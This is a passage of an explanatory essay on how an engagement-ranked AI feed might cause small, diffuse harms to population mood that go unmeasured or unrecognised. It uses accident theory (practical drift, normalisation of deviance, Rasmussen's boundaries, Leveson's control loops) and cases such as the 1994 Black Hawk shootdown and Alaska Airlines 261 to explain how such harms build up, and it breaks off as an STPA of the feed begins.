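# Detecting when deployed AI slowly begins to harm a society

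## What is a harm that a society does not notice?

Some technologies do damage that appears only in the statistics of a whole population. Such a *diffuse harm* is spread over many people in amounts too small, or too delayed, for any one case to reveal it. Leaded petrol is the familiar example. No child could identify the day exhaust fumes harmed them, and researchers had to find the effect by comparing blood samples and test scores across large groups. AI systems could plausibly cause diffuse harm because they reach so many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people who encounter AI-generated content every day in the hundreds of millions.

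Suppose a social media feed has 100 million users. The feed is a *recommender system*, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. It uses *engagement-based ranking*, which puts the posts a user is most likely to click, watch, react to or reply to at the top. Suppose also that a year of use raises every user's score on a questionnaire about low mood by 0.03 of a *standard deviation* (SD), the usual spread of scores across people. On a questionnaire with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, that is a rise of 0.3 points, too small for any user or doctor to notice.

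Suppose a problem worth treating begins 2 SD above the mean. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the share of people past that line before the feed arrives is 1 − Φ(2), or 2.28%, where Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z. Raising everybody's score by 0.03 SD has the same effect as lowering the line to 1.97 SD, and 1 − Φ(1.97) is 2.44%. The difference, before rounding, is 0.167 percentage points, or about 167,000 more people with the problem in a population of 100 million.

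None of the users past the line can show that the feed put them there. About 2.44 million users are now past it, and about 2.28 million of them would have been anyway, so the odds are nearly fourteen to one that any given one of them would be past it without the feed.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* ranks this among the most basic principles of disease prevention. Rose found, for example, that a population's average alcohol consumption closely tracked its prevalence of problem drinking, and that a fall of only 15 ml a week in the average went with a considerable fall in prevalence, according to *Public mental health from an international perspective*. Schmidt (2013), in *Beyond Uncertainty Factors*, gives another example, based in part on work by Bernard Weiss.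 In a population of 260 million with a mean IQ of 100 and an SD of 15, about 6 million people score below 70. Schmidt reports that a 5-point fall in the mean would raise that number to 9.4 million, but a normal distribution gives about 12.4 million, slightly more than double the original number.

The figure of 167,000 depends on the feed moving everybody equally. If the same average shift came from one user in ten moving by 0.3 SD and the rest not moving, about 218,000 more people would cross the line. If the feed affected only people far below the line, nobody would cross it. Real distributions change shape as well as position. In *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, Penman and Johnson (2006) doubted that shifting the whole population is necessarily the best strategy for adult obesity.

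A user whose score goes from 1.98 to 2.01 SD crosses the line for being a case but feels almost exactly the same. If the line is only a convention, the figure of 167,000 new cases overstates what has happened. The figure is more meaningful when the risk of a definite event, such as a suicide attempt, rises with the score. A small increase in everyone's risk then causes additional events among people who would not otherwise have experienced them.

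### Accidents, misuse and model drift

An AI *incident* is a dated event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused identifiable harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini chatbot telling a student to die in November 2024. Somebody can copy that message, investigate what went wrong and test a fix. Scale alone does not turn such incidents into diffuse harm. As Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, even a tiny failure rate yields many failures when people use a system millions of times. But an investigator could examine each of those failures by itself, whereas the feed offers no single failure to examine.

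The boundary is not perfectly sharp. In another incident from the same collection, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The outlets and the month are identifiable, but whatever their readers lost is diffuse.

In deliberate misuse, somebody intends the harm, as a fraudster does when cloning a relative's voice. The operators of the feed, by contrast, want people to keep scrolling and don't intend to lower anyone's mood. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise distinguishes manipulative content that malicious actors produce on purpose from unintended harms such as dependence on AI.

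The word "drift" causes more confusion, because engineers already use it for a decline in a model's performance as the data it receives in use move away from the data it was trained on. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places checks for this under "functionality" (whether the system continues to work as intended) and puts large-scale impacts on people in a separate category. The feed could pass every drift test, and its predictions of what people will click might even improve, while their mood worsens. "Practical drift" means something different again, the slow separation of an organisation's everyday practice from its written procedures.

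### Why it stays hidden

Such a harm is hard to notice largely because each effect is small. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) contrasts a dangerous chatbot answer, which anyone can copy and inspect, with a gradual change in a user's confidence or reliance, which may leave no comparable trace. Delay also makes the harm harder to detect. By the time mood scores change, the company may have altered the ranking many times, and many users will have started using other apps too.

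Other events in the same period, such as a rent increase or an election, may also change mood by more than 0.03 SD. The direction of causation can be unclear too. Li and colleagues observe that if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. To separate these possibilities, an investigator needs a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened without the system. If nearly everyone uses a feed, there are few non-users to build a baseline from, and they are unlikely to resemble the users. Even with a fair comparison, detecting an effect this small takes a very large sample.

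Technology can cause such a harm while working as specified. Großmann gives the example of predictive policing software that directs patrols to the districts with the most recorded crime. More police in a district observe more crime there, and when their records are fed back into the software, it sends still more police. This can become a runaway feedback loop even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go. An engineer who checked the software against its specification might find no fault in it. The problem lies in the *sociotechnical system*, which is the technology together with the people, organisations and rules that run, use and regulate it. The same is true of the feed, which is specified to produce engagement and does so.

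The 2026 Singapore Consensus is an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from universities, companies and governments. It describes the downstream consequences of AI as "diffuse and systemic", hard to characterise with confidence, and greatly under-emphasised in current research.

### Unmeasured, unrecognised, not acted on

When a harm of this kind is discovered after some years, people ask why nobody noticed. This single question covers several failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

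The harm may have gone *unmeasured*. The company behind the feed logs clicks, viewing time and return visits, but not mood, so the 0.03 SD change is not recorded anywhere. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report named the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as a major obstacle to monitoring. Harms can also go unmeasured for good reasons. Rao and colleagues left societal indicators out of their report to keep the task tractable, and covered only AI systems and the components that interact with them directly.

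A harm can also be measured but go *unrecognised*. Suppose the company does run a yearly survey, and an analyst finds that the average has risen by three tenths of a point. Most researchers would call that negligible, and the analyst attributes it to noise or the economy. Nobody has hidden the result, but nobody has multiplied the effect by 100 million to estimate the total harm.

A society can also fail to notice a harm because it has no category for it. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to sort 5.7 million summaries of Reddit posts. They found harms that expert frameworks had overlooked, including distinct kinds of privacy violation, and could track others as they developed, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Users had been describing these harms in public. But the method relies on complaints, so it would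 miss changes too small for a user to complain about, such as a shift of three tenths of a point in their score.

Finally, a harm may be recognised but *not acted on*. Someone writes a memo identifying the feed as the probable cause, but the ranking stays as it is because a change would reduce viewing time or because nobody has the job of deciding. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly.

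Incentives probably matter here. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to securities filings that the companies involved made before and after each incident. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. They attribute this to such harms falling on everyone, so that no single person can hold the company to account. The filings cannot show which of the failures lay behind a company's silence. US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would think important, so a company might know about a harm to the public and still judge that investors would not care.

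In practice, these failures can be hard to tell apart. A company that suspects bad news may decide not to collect the data, and its inaction then looks like ignorance from outside. Internal documents are therefore important evidence in any particular case, because they record who had which number, when, and what they took it to mean. The right remedy also depends on which failure occurred. A new survey helps if nobody has measured the harm, but not if a memo already documents it and nobody has both the duty and the power to respond.

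### How far "harm" should stretch

One objection is that if a shift too small for anyone to feel can count as a harm, then almost any social change might qualify, and people can call whatever they dislike a "safety" problem.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of "safety" has widened in writing about AI. Safety engineers call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In writing about AI, the word has come to cover new kinds of problems, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as reduced emotional wellbeing. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained after the 2023 AI summit in Britain that its declaration had extended safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace-safety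 regulator also having to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether broadening the term "safety" is progress. They think it helps risk managers see harms they would have missed and pushes developers to say which harms they mean, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the term will no longer guide anyone's decisions.

The objection has more force against loose talk of AI's "impact on society" than against the tail calculation. If the threshold at 2 SD marks severe depression, the extra cases come close to the psychological injuries that engineers' older definition already covered, and only the way they are caused is new. But the objectors are right that somebody has to say beforehand what the threshold marks. Großmann similarly argues that "misalignment", the failure of an AI system to do what people intend, becomes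 a catch-all that no evidence could refute if observers may infer it from any bad outcome in hindsight.

Nor does a change in people amount to damage. Li and colleagues note that advice exists to change people, and that studies of AI companions have reported momentary falls in loneliness. They would have an assessor name an adverse outcome and then examine its relation to the use of AI. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) adds that whoever designs a measurement should explain why an effect is more than a trivial difference. Together these requirements give a workable test. A change counts as a diffuse harm if:

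1. somebody named the adverse outcome before looking at the data, and can say for whom it is worse and why;
2. they also said how large a change would matter, in people or events as well as in SDs;
3. a comparison with a counterfactual baseline indicates that the outcome would have been rarer without the system.

Rising depression is a candidate for a harm that a society does not notice, and a growing readiness to excuse political violence probably is too. A feed that makes its users 0.03 SD more favorable to lower tariffs does not qualify, because whether that change is a loss is a political question on which people disagree. When an outcome is plainly bad and the change is large enough, but nobody has yet made the comparison that would test its cause, the pattern is a *signal*, meaning that it justifies an investigation but does not prove the cause.

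Under the test, an analyst who finds an unexpected change in old data cannot call it a harm on that evidence alone. The analyst has to specify the outcome and then look for the change again in new data, which takes time, and the feed keeps running meanwhile.

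## How do organisations that follow their own rules drift into disaster?

Safety researchers have spent half a century studying how harm builds up in organisations whose people are mostly doing their jobs, a problem close to that of the feed. They study accidents, where the final harm has a date and a death toll, but the build-up is often diffuse. It consists of small decisions, spread over years and departments, that looked harmless when people made them.

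### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. After the 1991 Gulf War a coalition had closed the airspace north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft, to protect Kurdish refugees. Fighters patrolled this no-fly zone and helicopters carried officials and supplies within it. Controllers aboard an AWACS, an aircraft with a long-range radar, had the job of keeping track of both. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, reconstruct what happened:

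1. The Black Hawks entered the zone before the fighters had swept it for hostile aircraft. A standing order forbade this, but the helicopters had an official exception because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town near the border. Nobody had told the fighter pilots.
2. The helicopter pilots kept using the radio frequency and electronic identification code for flights outside the zone. They did not know that the zone had its own code.
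3. After half an hour on the ground at Zakhu, they left for Irbil, deep inside the zone. They gave the AWACS controller a call sign for their destination, which the controller neither recognised nor looked up.
4. The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters had first entered. At that point mountains hid the helicopters from the radar, and the letter H that marked them disappeared from the controllers' screens.
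5. Two minutes later the lead F-15 pilot found a low, slow aircraft on his radar. He queried it electronically in two modes and got no valid reply in one and only a momentary reply in the other. He reported the contact twice. The controllers first told him they had nothing there, then that they had a radar return, but never that it might be friendly.
6. The lead pilot flew past for a look and took the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", and later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.
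7. Each pilot fired at one helicopter.

An Air Force official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. Many of them were ordinary practice. Aircraft entering the zone normally passed from one AWACS controller to another, but crews had got used to leaving helicopters with the first controller. Helicopters usually stayed at the edge of the zone and soon left, so two handovers probably seemed a waste of effort.

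There was also a reason for the wrong radio frequency. The commander of the operation testified that staff had presented it to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots could switch off the anti-jamming mode and had orders to do so for several types of aircraft, but not for Black Hawks.

The commander also believed that the fighter pilots knew the helicopters' schedule. He flew with an F-16 squadron and had seen the schedule in its briefings. But the head of that squadron had gone out of his way to get it, because F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. F-15s did not fly that low, and their squadron leader had never asked for the schedule.

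### Practice leaves the rules

Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, wrote *Friendly Fire* (2000) about the shootdown. He coined the term *practical drift* to explain how practice there had departed from the written rules. His model has two variables: how closely the units of an organisation depend on each other, and whether people follow the rules or do what their immediate task seems to require. *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) describes the four states that result. The last column below applies them to the no-fly zone.

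| State | Dependence between units | People go by | In the no-fly zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Close | Rules | Planners write one set of orders for all aircrews |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | Crews follow the orders, though fighters and helicopters seldom meet |
| Applied | Loose | The task | Controllers stop handing helicopters over; helicopters go in before the sweep |
| Failed | Close | The task | Helicopters fly deep into the zone as the fighters arrive |

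An organisation can stay in the applied state for years. Each uneventful day makes the written rules look less necessary, and newcomers learn the job from colleagues instead of the manual. People adapt their own practice but still assume that everyone outside their group follows the original rules. This does no harm while the groups rarely meet. But when a chance event suddenly makes them depend on each other, each group acts on beliefs about the other that are years out of date.

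Managers usually respond to a disaster by tightening the rules. Snook thought this could start the cycle again, because a rule written for the worst case fits ordinary work badly and people soon find ways around it.

Snook traced the missed handover to a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues dispute this, saying that helicopters stayed with the first controller even when the two sat together. This corrects a detail but supports the general theory, because it means the accident depended less on that day's bad luck and more on settled practice.

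Indiscipline is a harder problem for Snook's theory of practical drift, which explains the missing handover well but is less convincing when a pilot skips a call he knows he has to make. The rules required a pilot who met an unidentified aircraft to report it to a senior officer aboard the AWACS, and the lead pilot did not. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, notes that the accident board had evidence that the pilots knew of this duty. About a week earlier, the director of operations had reminded fighter pilots of it after F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. Officials blamed poor discipline among F-15 crews.

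### Warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner described the long build-up to such accidents in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), using the reports of public inquiries. According to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, he divided a disaster into stages. People begin with accepted beliefs about the hazards they face and take precautions to match. During an *incubation period*, they overlook or misread a growing number of events that contradict those beliefs. A triggering event then reveals that the beliefs were wrong, the disaster and the rescue follow, and inquiries help society revise its beliefs.

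Turner gave several reasons why people miss the warnings, and the shootdown illustrates most of them. People hold rigid beliefs, concentrate on a conspicuous problem that hides a bigger one, or disregard complaints from outsiders. Helicopter pilots later testified that, six months before the shootdown, they had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, and had said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. The Army installed new radios after the accident. Information also gets lost in complicated situations. The AWACS crew removed the helicopters' symbol from the display partly to avoid showing an inaccurate picture to commanders on the ground, who saw the same display.

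Precautions also go out of date. When the mission changed in 1991, the coalition reorganised but did not update its operations plan. The reorganisation abolished the post that coordinated the Army's helicopters with the Air Force. Finally, people are reluctant to fear the worst. F-15 crews had so many close calls that they held a safety meeting about them a week before the shootdown, but it evidently did not solve the problem.

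The psychologist James Reason described a similar idea, the *latent failure*, which is a weakness built in by earlier decisions that does no visible damage until it combines with other conditions. He compared such weaknesses to pathogens present in a body before it becomes ill. Hazardous systems have several layers of defence. In Reason's model, each layer has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

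Suppose a system has four layers, and each fails once in 100 times, independently of the others. All four fail together once in 100 million times. If a budget cut weakens every layer until it fails once in ten times, all four fail together once in 10,000 times, which is 10,000 times as often as before. But an inspector who looks at only one layer would see that it still works nine times out of ten and fails ten times as often as before.

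In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker objects that Reason's Swiss cheese model is static. Investigators can easily find the holes after an accident, but the model does not explain how the holes grew or why capable people inside the organisation did not see them as holes.

### Seeing the damage and getting used to it

In Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people did see the damage. *Challenger* was lost in 1986 when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a page from a risk engineering course, describes what led to the loss. The joints were designed never to fail, but O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. Engineers tracked the damage, but because it had never led to an accident, people came to feel that it was not dangerous, and managers approved formal waivers that let the flights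 continue. The last launch took place on an unusually cold day, and the seals performed worse than usual.

Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Unlike the AWACS crews, who had slipped into a habit that nobody wrote down, NASA's staff departed from the norm through the organisation's own procedures, recording the damage and signing the waivers.

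Their evidence was weaker than it felt. If one damaged flight in ten ended in disaster, the chance of 14 damaged flights in a row returning safely would still be 0.9 to the power of 14, or about 23%. So 14 safe returns cannot rule out a risk that nobody would accept, and flights in warm weather are weak evidence about a launch in the cold.

Vaughan attributed this to competition, NASA's structure and its regulators rather than to individual carelessness. These affected who had which information and how they interpreted it. The pattern returned in 2003. Foam from the external tank had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. On *Columbia*'s last flight, foam damaged the thermal protection, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry.

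### Why the movement has a direction

When people change how they work, the changes tend to make the work more dangerous rather than safer, and *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains why. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, pictured an organisation's work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if it crosses the first, and its workload becomes unacceptable if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, and an organisation that crosses it may have an accident.

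Inside these boundaries people have a good deal of freedom to try things out. Rasmussen compared the resulting variation to Brownian movement, the random jostling of particles in a gas. But managers also push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort to avoid overload. Both of these steady pressures move the work towards the third boundary. Safety campaigns counter the constant pressure to cut costs only for as long as somebody keeps them up.

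A small calculation shows how hard this is to notice. Suppose an organisation starts 100 units from the third boundary and drifts 0.1 units a day closer to it on average, while ordinary variation moves it randomly towards or away from the boundary by about 2 units a day. After 100 days the steady drift is 10 units, but the random movement is typically about 20, so anyone watching sees only noise. After 1,000 days the steady drift is 100 units, enough to use up the whole margin, while the random movement is typically about 63.

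The people doing the work also cannot see where the third boundary is. When a system has several defences, breaking one has no immediate effect because the others hold. Whether one person's shortcut is safe therefore depends on the shortcuts others are taking elsewhere. Rasmussen concluded that redundant defences are likely to decay over time wherever cost dominates.

His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram traces the accident back through six areas of work. Decisions by designers, the shipyard, truck companies and passenger managers made the ship less stable, because equipment had added weight, trucks were overloaded and there were too many passengers. Managers also moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and pushed to save time.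 The docking procedure changed, and the crew developed unsafe shortcuts. An analyst can easily combine these decisions afterwards, but at the time the person counting passengers had no reason to think about the berth.

Rasmussen concluded that if so many people have prepared an accident, removing the one act that set it off will probably only delay it until something else triggers it. He also doubted that wider safety margins help much by themselves, since people tend to use them up, as his examples of ships' radar and anti-lock brakes suggest. He preferred to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise near it. That requires measurement, and he warned, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

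*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* later turned his diagram into a computer simulation. Under pressure to improve its performance, the simulated organisation drifts as he described and ends up operating close to catastrophic failure. This shows that the mechanism is coherent and that the pressures he named are enough to produce this drift, but it is weak evidence about real organisations because the modellers built those pressures in.

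### When the rules move too

Dekker's main example of *drift into failure* is a case in which the rules themselves changed, unlike the shootdown, where practice changed but the written orders mostly did not. In 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 airliner, crashed into the sea off California. On this aircraft, a nut and a long screw, called the jackscrew, hold and move the horizontal part of the tail. They need grease to keep the thread from wearing away. The thread failed in flight and the aircraft became uncontrollable.

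| Year | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's recommendation) | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 |

Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators shaped the guidance behind these intervals. No single extension looked reckless, and most were side effects of changes to the general maintenance schedule. With the regulator's agreement, the airline also extended the interval between wear checks from 2,500 to about 9,550 flight hours, though the manufacturer had recommended a check every 3,600. Dekker notes that nobody broke a rule or a law.

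He explains the direction of the drift by what people could measure. An airline can quickly see how much money a longer interval between checks saves, but not how much safety it has lost. Each safe landing looks like proof that the last extension was fine, so the next extension starts from the new interval. What counts as a problem also changes with the practice. Before 1985, a mechanic might have reported a wear check missed at 2,500 hours as an incident, but by 1996 the schedule no longer included a check at that point.

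The approved interval was probably not the whole cause. The screw that investigators recovered from the sea showed no sign of adequate grease from the last scheduled lubrication, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any, so somebody probably skipped that job or did it badly. But the long interval made the lapse much worse, because a missed lubrication leaves the screw dry for about 600 hours on a 300-hour schedule and about 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour schedule.

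### Is drift visible only afterwards?

These accounts share the weakness of being written with hindsight. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike simply by doing so. An investigator who looks for departures from procedure will therefore find some in any organisation, whether or not they contributed to the accident. Dekker has pointed out that just as many departures may precede safe outcomes. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argues that drift is normally a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn to cope with situations the rules don't cover.

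The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote that accident investigations are "left censored" because they examine systems that failed and ignore similar ones that did not. Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 organisations drift and the other 200 don't, and that 1% of each group has a disaster. Eight of the ten disasters will be in organisations that drifted. A researcher who studies only those ten organisations may well blame drift, and would have to study the other 990 as well to find that it makes no difference in this example.

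Few researchers have tried to make the comparison that Perrow wanted. A group at Berkeley looked at organisations that perform reliably in demanding conditions, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, but studying only successes has the same flaw as studying only failures. *Unsettling Settled Knowing* comes closer. It reports a two-year study of a hospital merger that brought together two neonatal intensive care units, whose staff had similar training but had developed different ways of working. In Snook's terms, two units that had drifted apart suddenly depended on each other. Novices struggled to learn a consistent way of doing the job, and their difficulties prompted the experts to compare and reconcile their practices. We can't tell from one merger how often this happens, but the case suggests that the step from Snook's third state to his fourth is not inevitable if somebody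 exposes the differences in time.

Defenders of the theories can fairly reply that drift towards danger covers more than broken rules. According to the risk-engineering course, it includes changes in what people think is risky and in what they prioritise, so a finding that safe organisations also break rules does not refute the theories. The theorists were aware of the problem of hindsight. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly by what people learned later, and Dekker's purpose is to explain why bad decisions seemed sensible at the time.

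The Alaska case gives the best answer because the lubrication intervals were in the maintenance documents before the crash. Somebody could have plotted them in 1996 and seen a more than sevenfold rise without knowing about the crash in 2000. But the plot would not have shown that the new interval was dangerous. Airlines lengthen maintenance intervals on many parts that turn out to be more durable than expected, which is Hollnagel's drift to success.

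### Accidents that follow from reasonable beliefs

Downer (2010) argues in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that some disasters come without warning, whereas Turner and Vaughan assume that there was a warning to miss. He defines an *epistemic accident* as one that occurs because a technological assumption proves false, even though people had good reasons to hold it.

On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane. The designers had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels, so that a tear would open a single panel like a flap and let the pressure out safely. The design tolerated cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers believed fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they reached that length. They did not know that tiny cracks along a row of rivets could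 suddenly join into a long one.

Boeing had tested the design by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, and no major cracks appeared. But the section was new and properly bonded, and the laboratory was dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flaws in the glue between its metal sheets, and had always flown in warm, salty air. No affordable test could have covered every combination of age, flaws and climate.

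Downer argues that, before an accident, a warning may look no different from the ordinary irregularities of working technology. Perrow had already argued that some accidents are unavoidable, but for a different reason. His "normal accidents", such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, happen when trivial faults combine in a complex and tightly connected system. The same combination will hardly ever recur, so engineers learn little from it. A false belief, by contrast, keeps causing accidents until somebody corrects it. When metal fatigue destroyed a de Havilland Comet airliner in 1954, investigators could not establish the cause, and a second Comet was lost in the same way just under three months later.

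Even the Aloha case is open to dispute. The industry knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skin crack, and the official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance. The airline replied that it had met every requirement and that its practice was typical. A fair way to separate Downer's accidents from Vaughan's is to ask whether people already had evidence against their belief. NASA had seen damage on 14 flights when its design goal was none, whereas Boeing's tests had agreed with its calculations. The Alaska jackscrew falls in between, because the manufacturer had received reports of excessive wear after only a year of flying and had responded by recommending the wear checks.

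### What the theories predict beforehand

None of these theories gives a date or a probability for an accident. The boundary of safe performance is blurred, it moves when the organisation or its technology changes, and accidents are too rare to show where it lies. But the theories do imply things that somebody could check before anything goes wrong:

- Where people feel costs every day and learn about safety only from rare accidents, most changes to procedures should go in the cheaper direction. If half of an airline's changes shortened its maintenance intervals, Rasmussen's pressures would be hard to find there.
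- Backup defences should perform worse than their owners believe when somebody tests each one separately.
- Groups that rarely work together should be wrong about each other's current practice. A questionnaire to both groups would show whether they are.
- Accidents from false beliefs should be more common in new kinds of technology than in familiar ones, as Downer expects, and laboratory tests will not catch all of them.

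A pattern of this kind would justify an investigation, but it would not show how close the danger is. Showing that requires measuring the remaining margin, and the usual statistics can mislead. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) discusses one reason, which applies when software operations track shares of a total, such as how staff divide their time. Suppose a team spends 50% of its time on new features, 48% on upkeep and 2% on testing its backups. A standard measure of distance treats moving two points from upkeep to features as twice as large a change as moving one point from backup testing to features, even though the second move halves the testing. Software also changes so fast that a monitoring scheme may be obsolete before the rare event it was meant to catch occurs.

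On the Alaska aircraft, mechanics could measure the margin by checking the play between nut and screw, which had a wear limit of 0.040 inches. In 1997 they measured exactly 0.040. The rules did not make clear what to do at the limit, the airline had no spare parts on site, and a later check gave a lower figure, so the aircraft went back into service. Nobody required technicians to record these readings, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in collecting them.

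## Does a theory of accidents fit an AI system that never crashes?

Turner's incubation period ends with a triggering event, which also starts the inquiry. Until two F-15s shot down the Black Hawks, few people had reason to ask why the helicopters were using the wrong radio frequency. A feed that worsens its users' mood by 0.03 SD may never cause an event like that, and its incubation period could then last as long as people use it.

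Macrae (2022) based the framework in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* on a single crash. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Macrae analysed 48 public reports on the crash and sorted its causes into five domains.

| Domain | Source of risk | Example from the crash |
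|---|---|---|
| Structural | Failures spread between connected parts | Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her path and could not predict where she was going |
| Organisational | Weak supervision and safety management | Uber had no dedicated safety manager for its tests and had cut the operators in each car from two to one |
| Technological | Limits of the machine's design | The software waited one second before acting on a hazard, to avoid braking for false alarms |
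| Epistemic | Gaps in what people know | Near misses waited days for review, because the fleet produced more of them than staff could analyse |
| Cultural | Shared values and habits | Managers prized the number of miles driven, which had little to do with progress in the technology |

Several of these weaknesses have a plausible counterpart in a company that runs a feed. Viewing time can take the place of miles driven, and an analyst who dismisses a rise of three tenths of a point as noise is doing roughly what the car's software did during its one-second wait. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single case. It is also harder to apply to diffuse harm, since most of the evidence from the crash exists only because somebody died at a known time and place. Police calculated that Herzberg would have crossed safely if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet. Uber would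 then have had the same weaknesses, but few outsiders would have learned of them.

### Safety as a control loop

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the analysis of the shootdown, has a theory that depends less on the event and treats safety as a problem of control. A thermostat is a simple *controller*. It has a goal, such as 20°C, and acts on a *process*, the temperature of the room, by switching the boiler on and off. A thermometer provides *feedback*. Its design also relies on a *process model*, a picture of how the process works, which here includes the assumption that running the boiler warms the room. In an organisation, the controller may be a program, a team or a regulator, and the process model may just be what people believe.

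*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out Leveson's four conditions for control. The controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Leveson argues that accidents often occur when the model does not match the process. For example, if somebody moves a heating system's thermometer next to an oven, the room goes cold even though every part of the system still works.

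Dobbe applies the conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the model behind the decisions should have included the harm a false accusation does to a family's finances and health, because officials could then have set limits to prevent that harm.

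The feed contains at least two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop the controller is the ranking software:

1. Its goal is the highest predicted engagement, with no limit on what happens to mood.
2. Its action is to put posts in order.
3. The process is a person who reads the posts and reacts to them.
4. The feedback consists of clicks, viewing time and return visits.
5. The process model is a statistical prediction of what this person will click next.

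In the outer loop, the controller is the product team, which changes the ranking formula and watches retention, the share of users who keep coming back. The team's process model is the belief that users who return benefit from the feed.

The team can change the ranking whenever it likes, and it could adopt a limit on harm to users' mood tomorrow. But it could not tell whether it was keeping to that limit, because it does not compare users' mood with a counterfactual baseline, such as the mood of similar people who do not see this ranking.

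Retention is a poor substitute for measuring harm. If low mood makes people close the app, retention falls when the feed does harm, and the team may partly correct the problem without knowing about it. But if low mood makes people scroll for longer, viewing time and perhaps retention rise, and the team will favour the ranking that causes the harm. The team cannot tell from these figures which is happening. It also reads every return visit as confirmation that returning users are well served, so the figures cannot correct that belief.

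### A short hazard analysis

Leveson and John Thomas turned the theory into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to the risk scores that doctors and pharmacists in most US states use to judge whether a patient might misuse prescription drugs. The researchers had no access to the scoring system or its data, and worked from manuals, legal documents and earlier research.

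They found that states wanted the scores to reduce addictions and overdoses, but the developers had optimised them to reduce drug diversion, which means illegal distribution or use that the prescriber did not intend. Reducing diversion serves the states' goal only if it saves lives. Jatho and colleagues concluded that the system could have the opposite effect, as might happen if patients who lost a prescription turned to street drugs.

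The feed has a similar gap between serving people and holding their attention. An STPA of it would have four steps.

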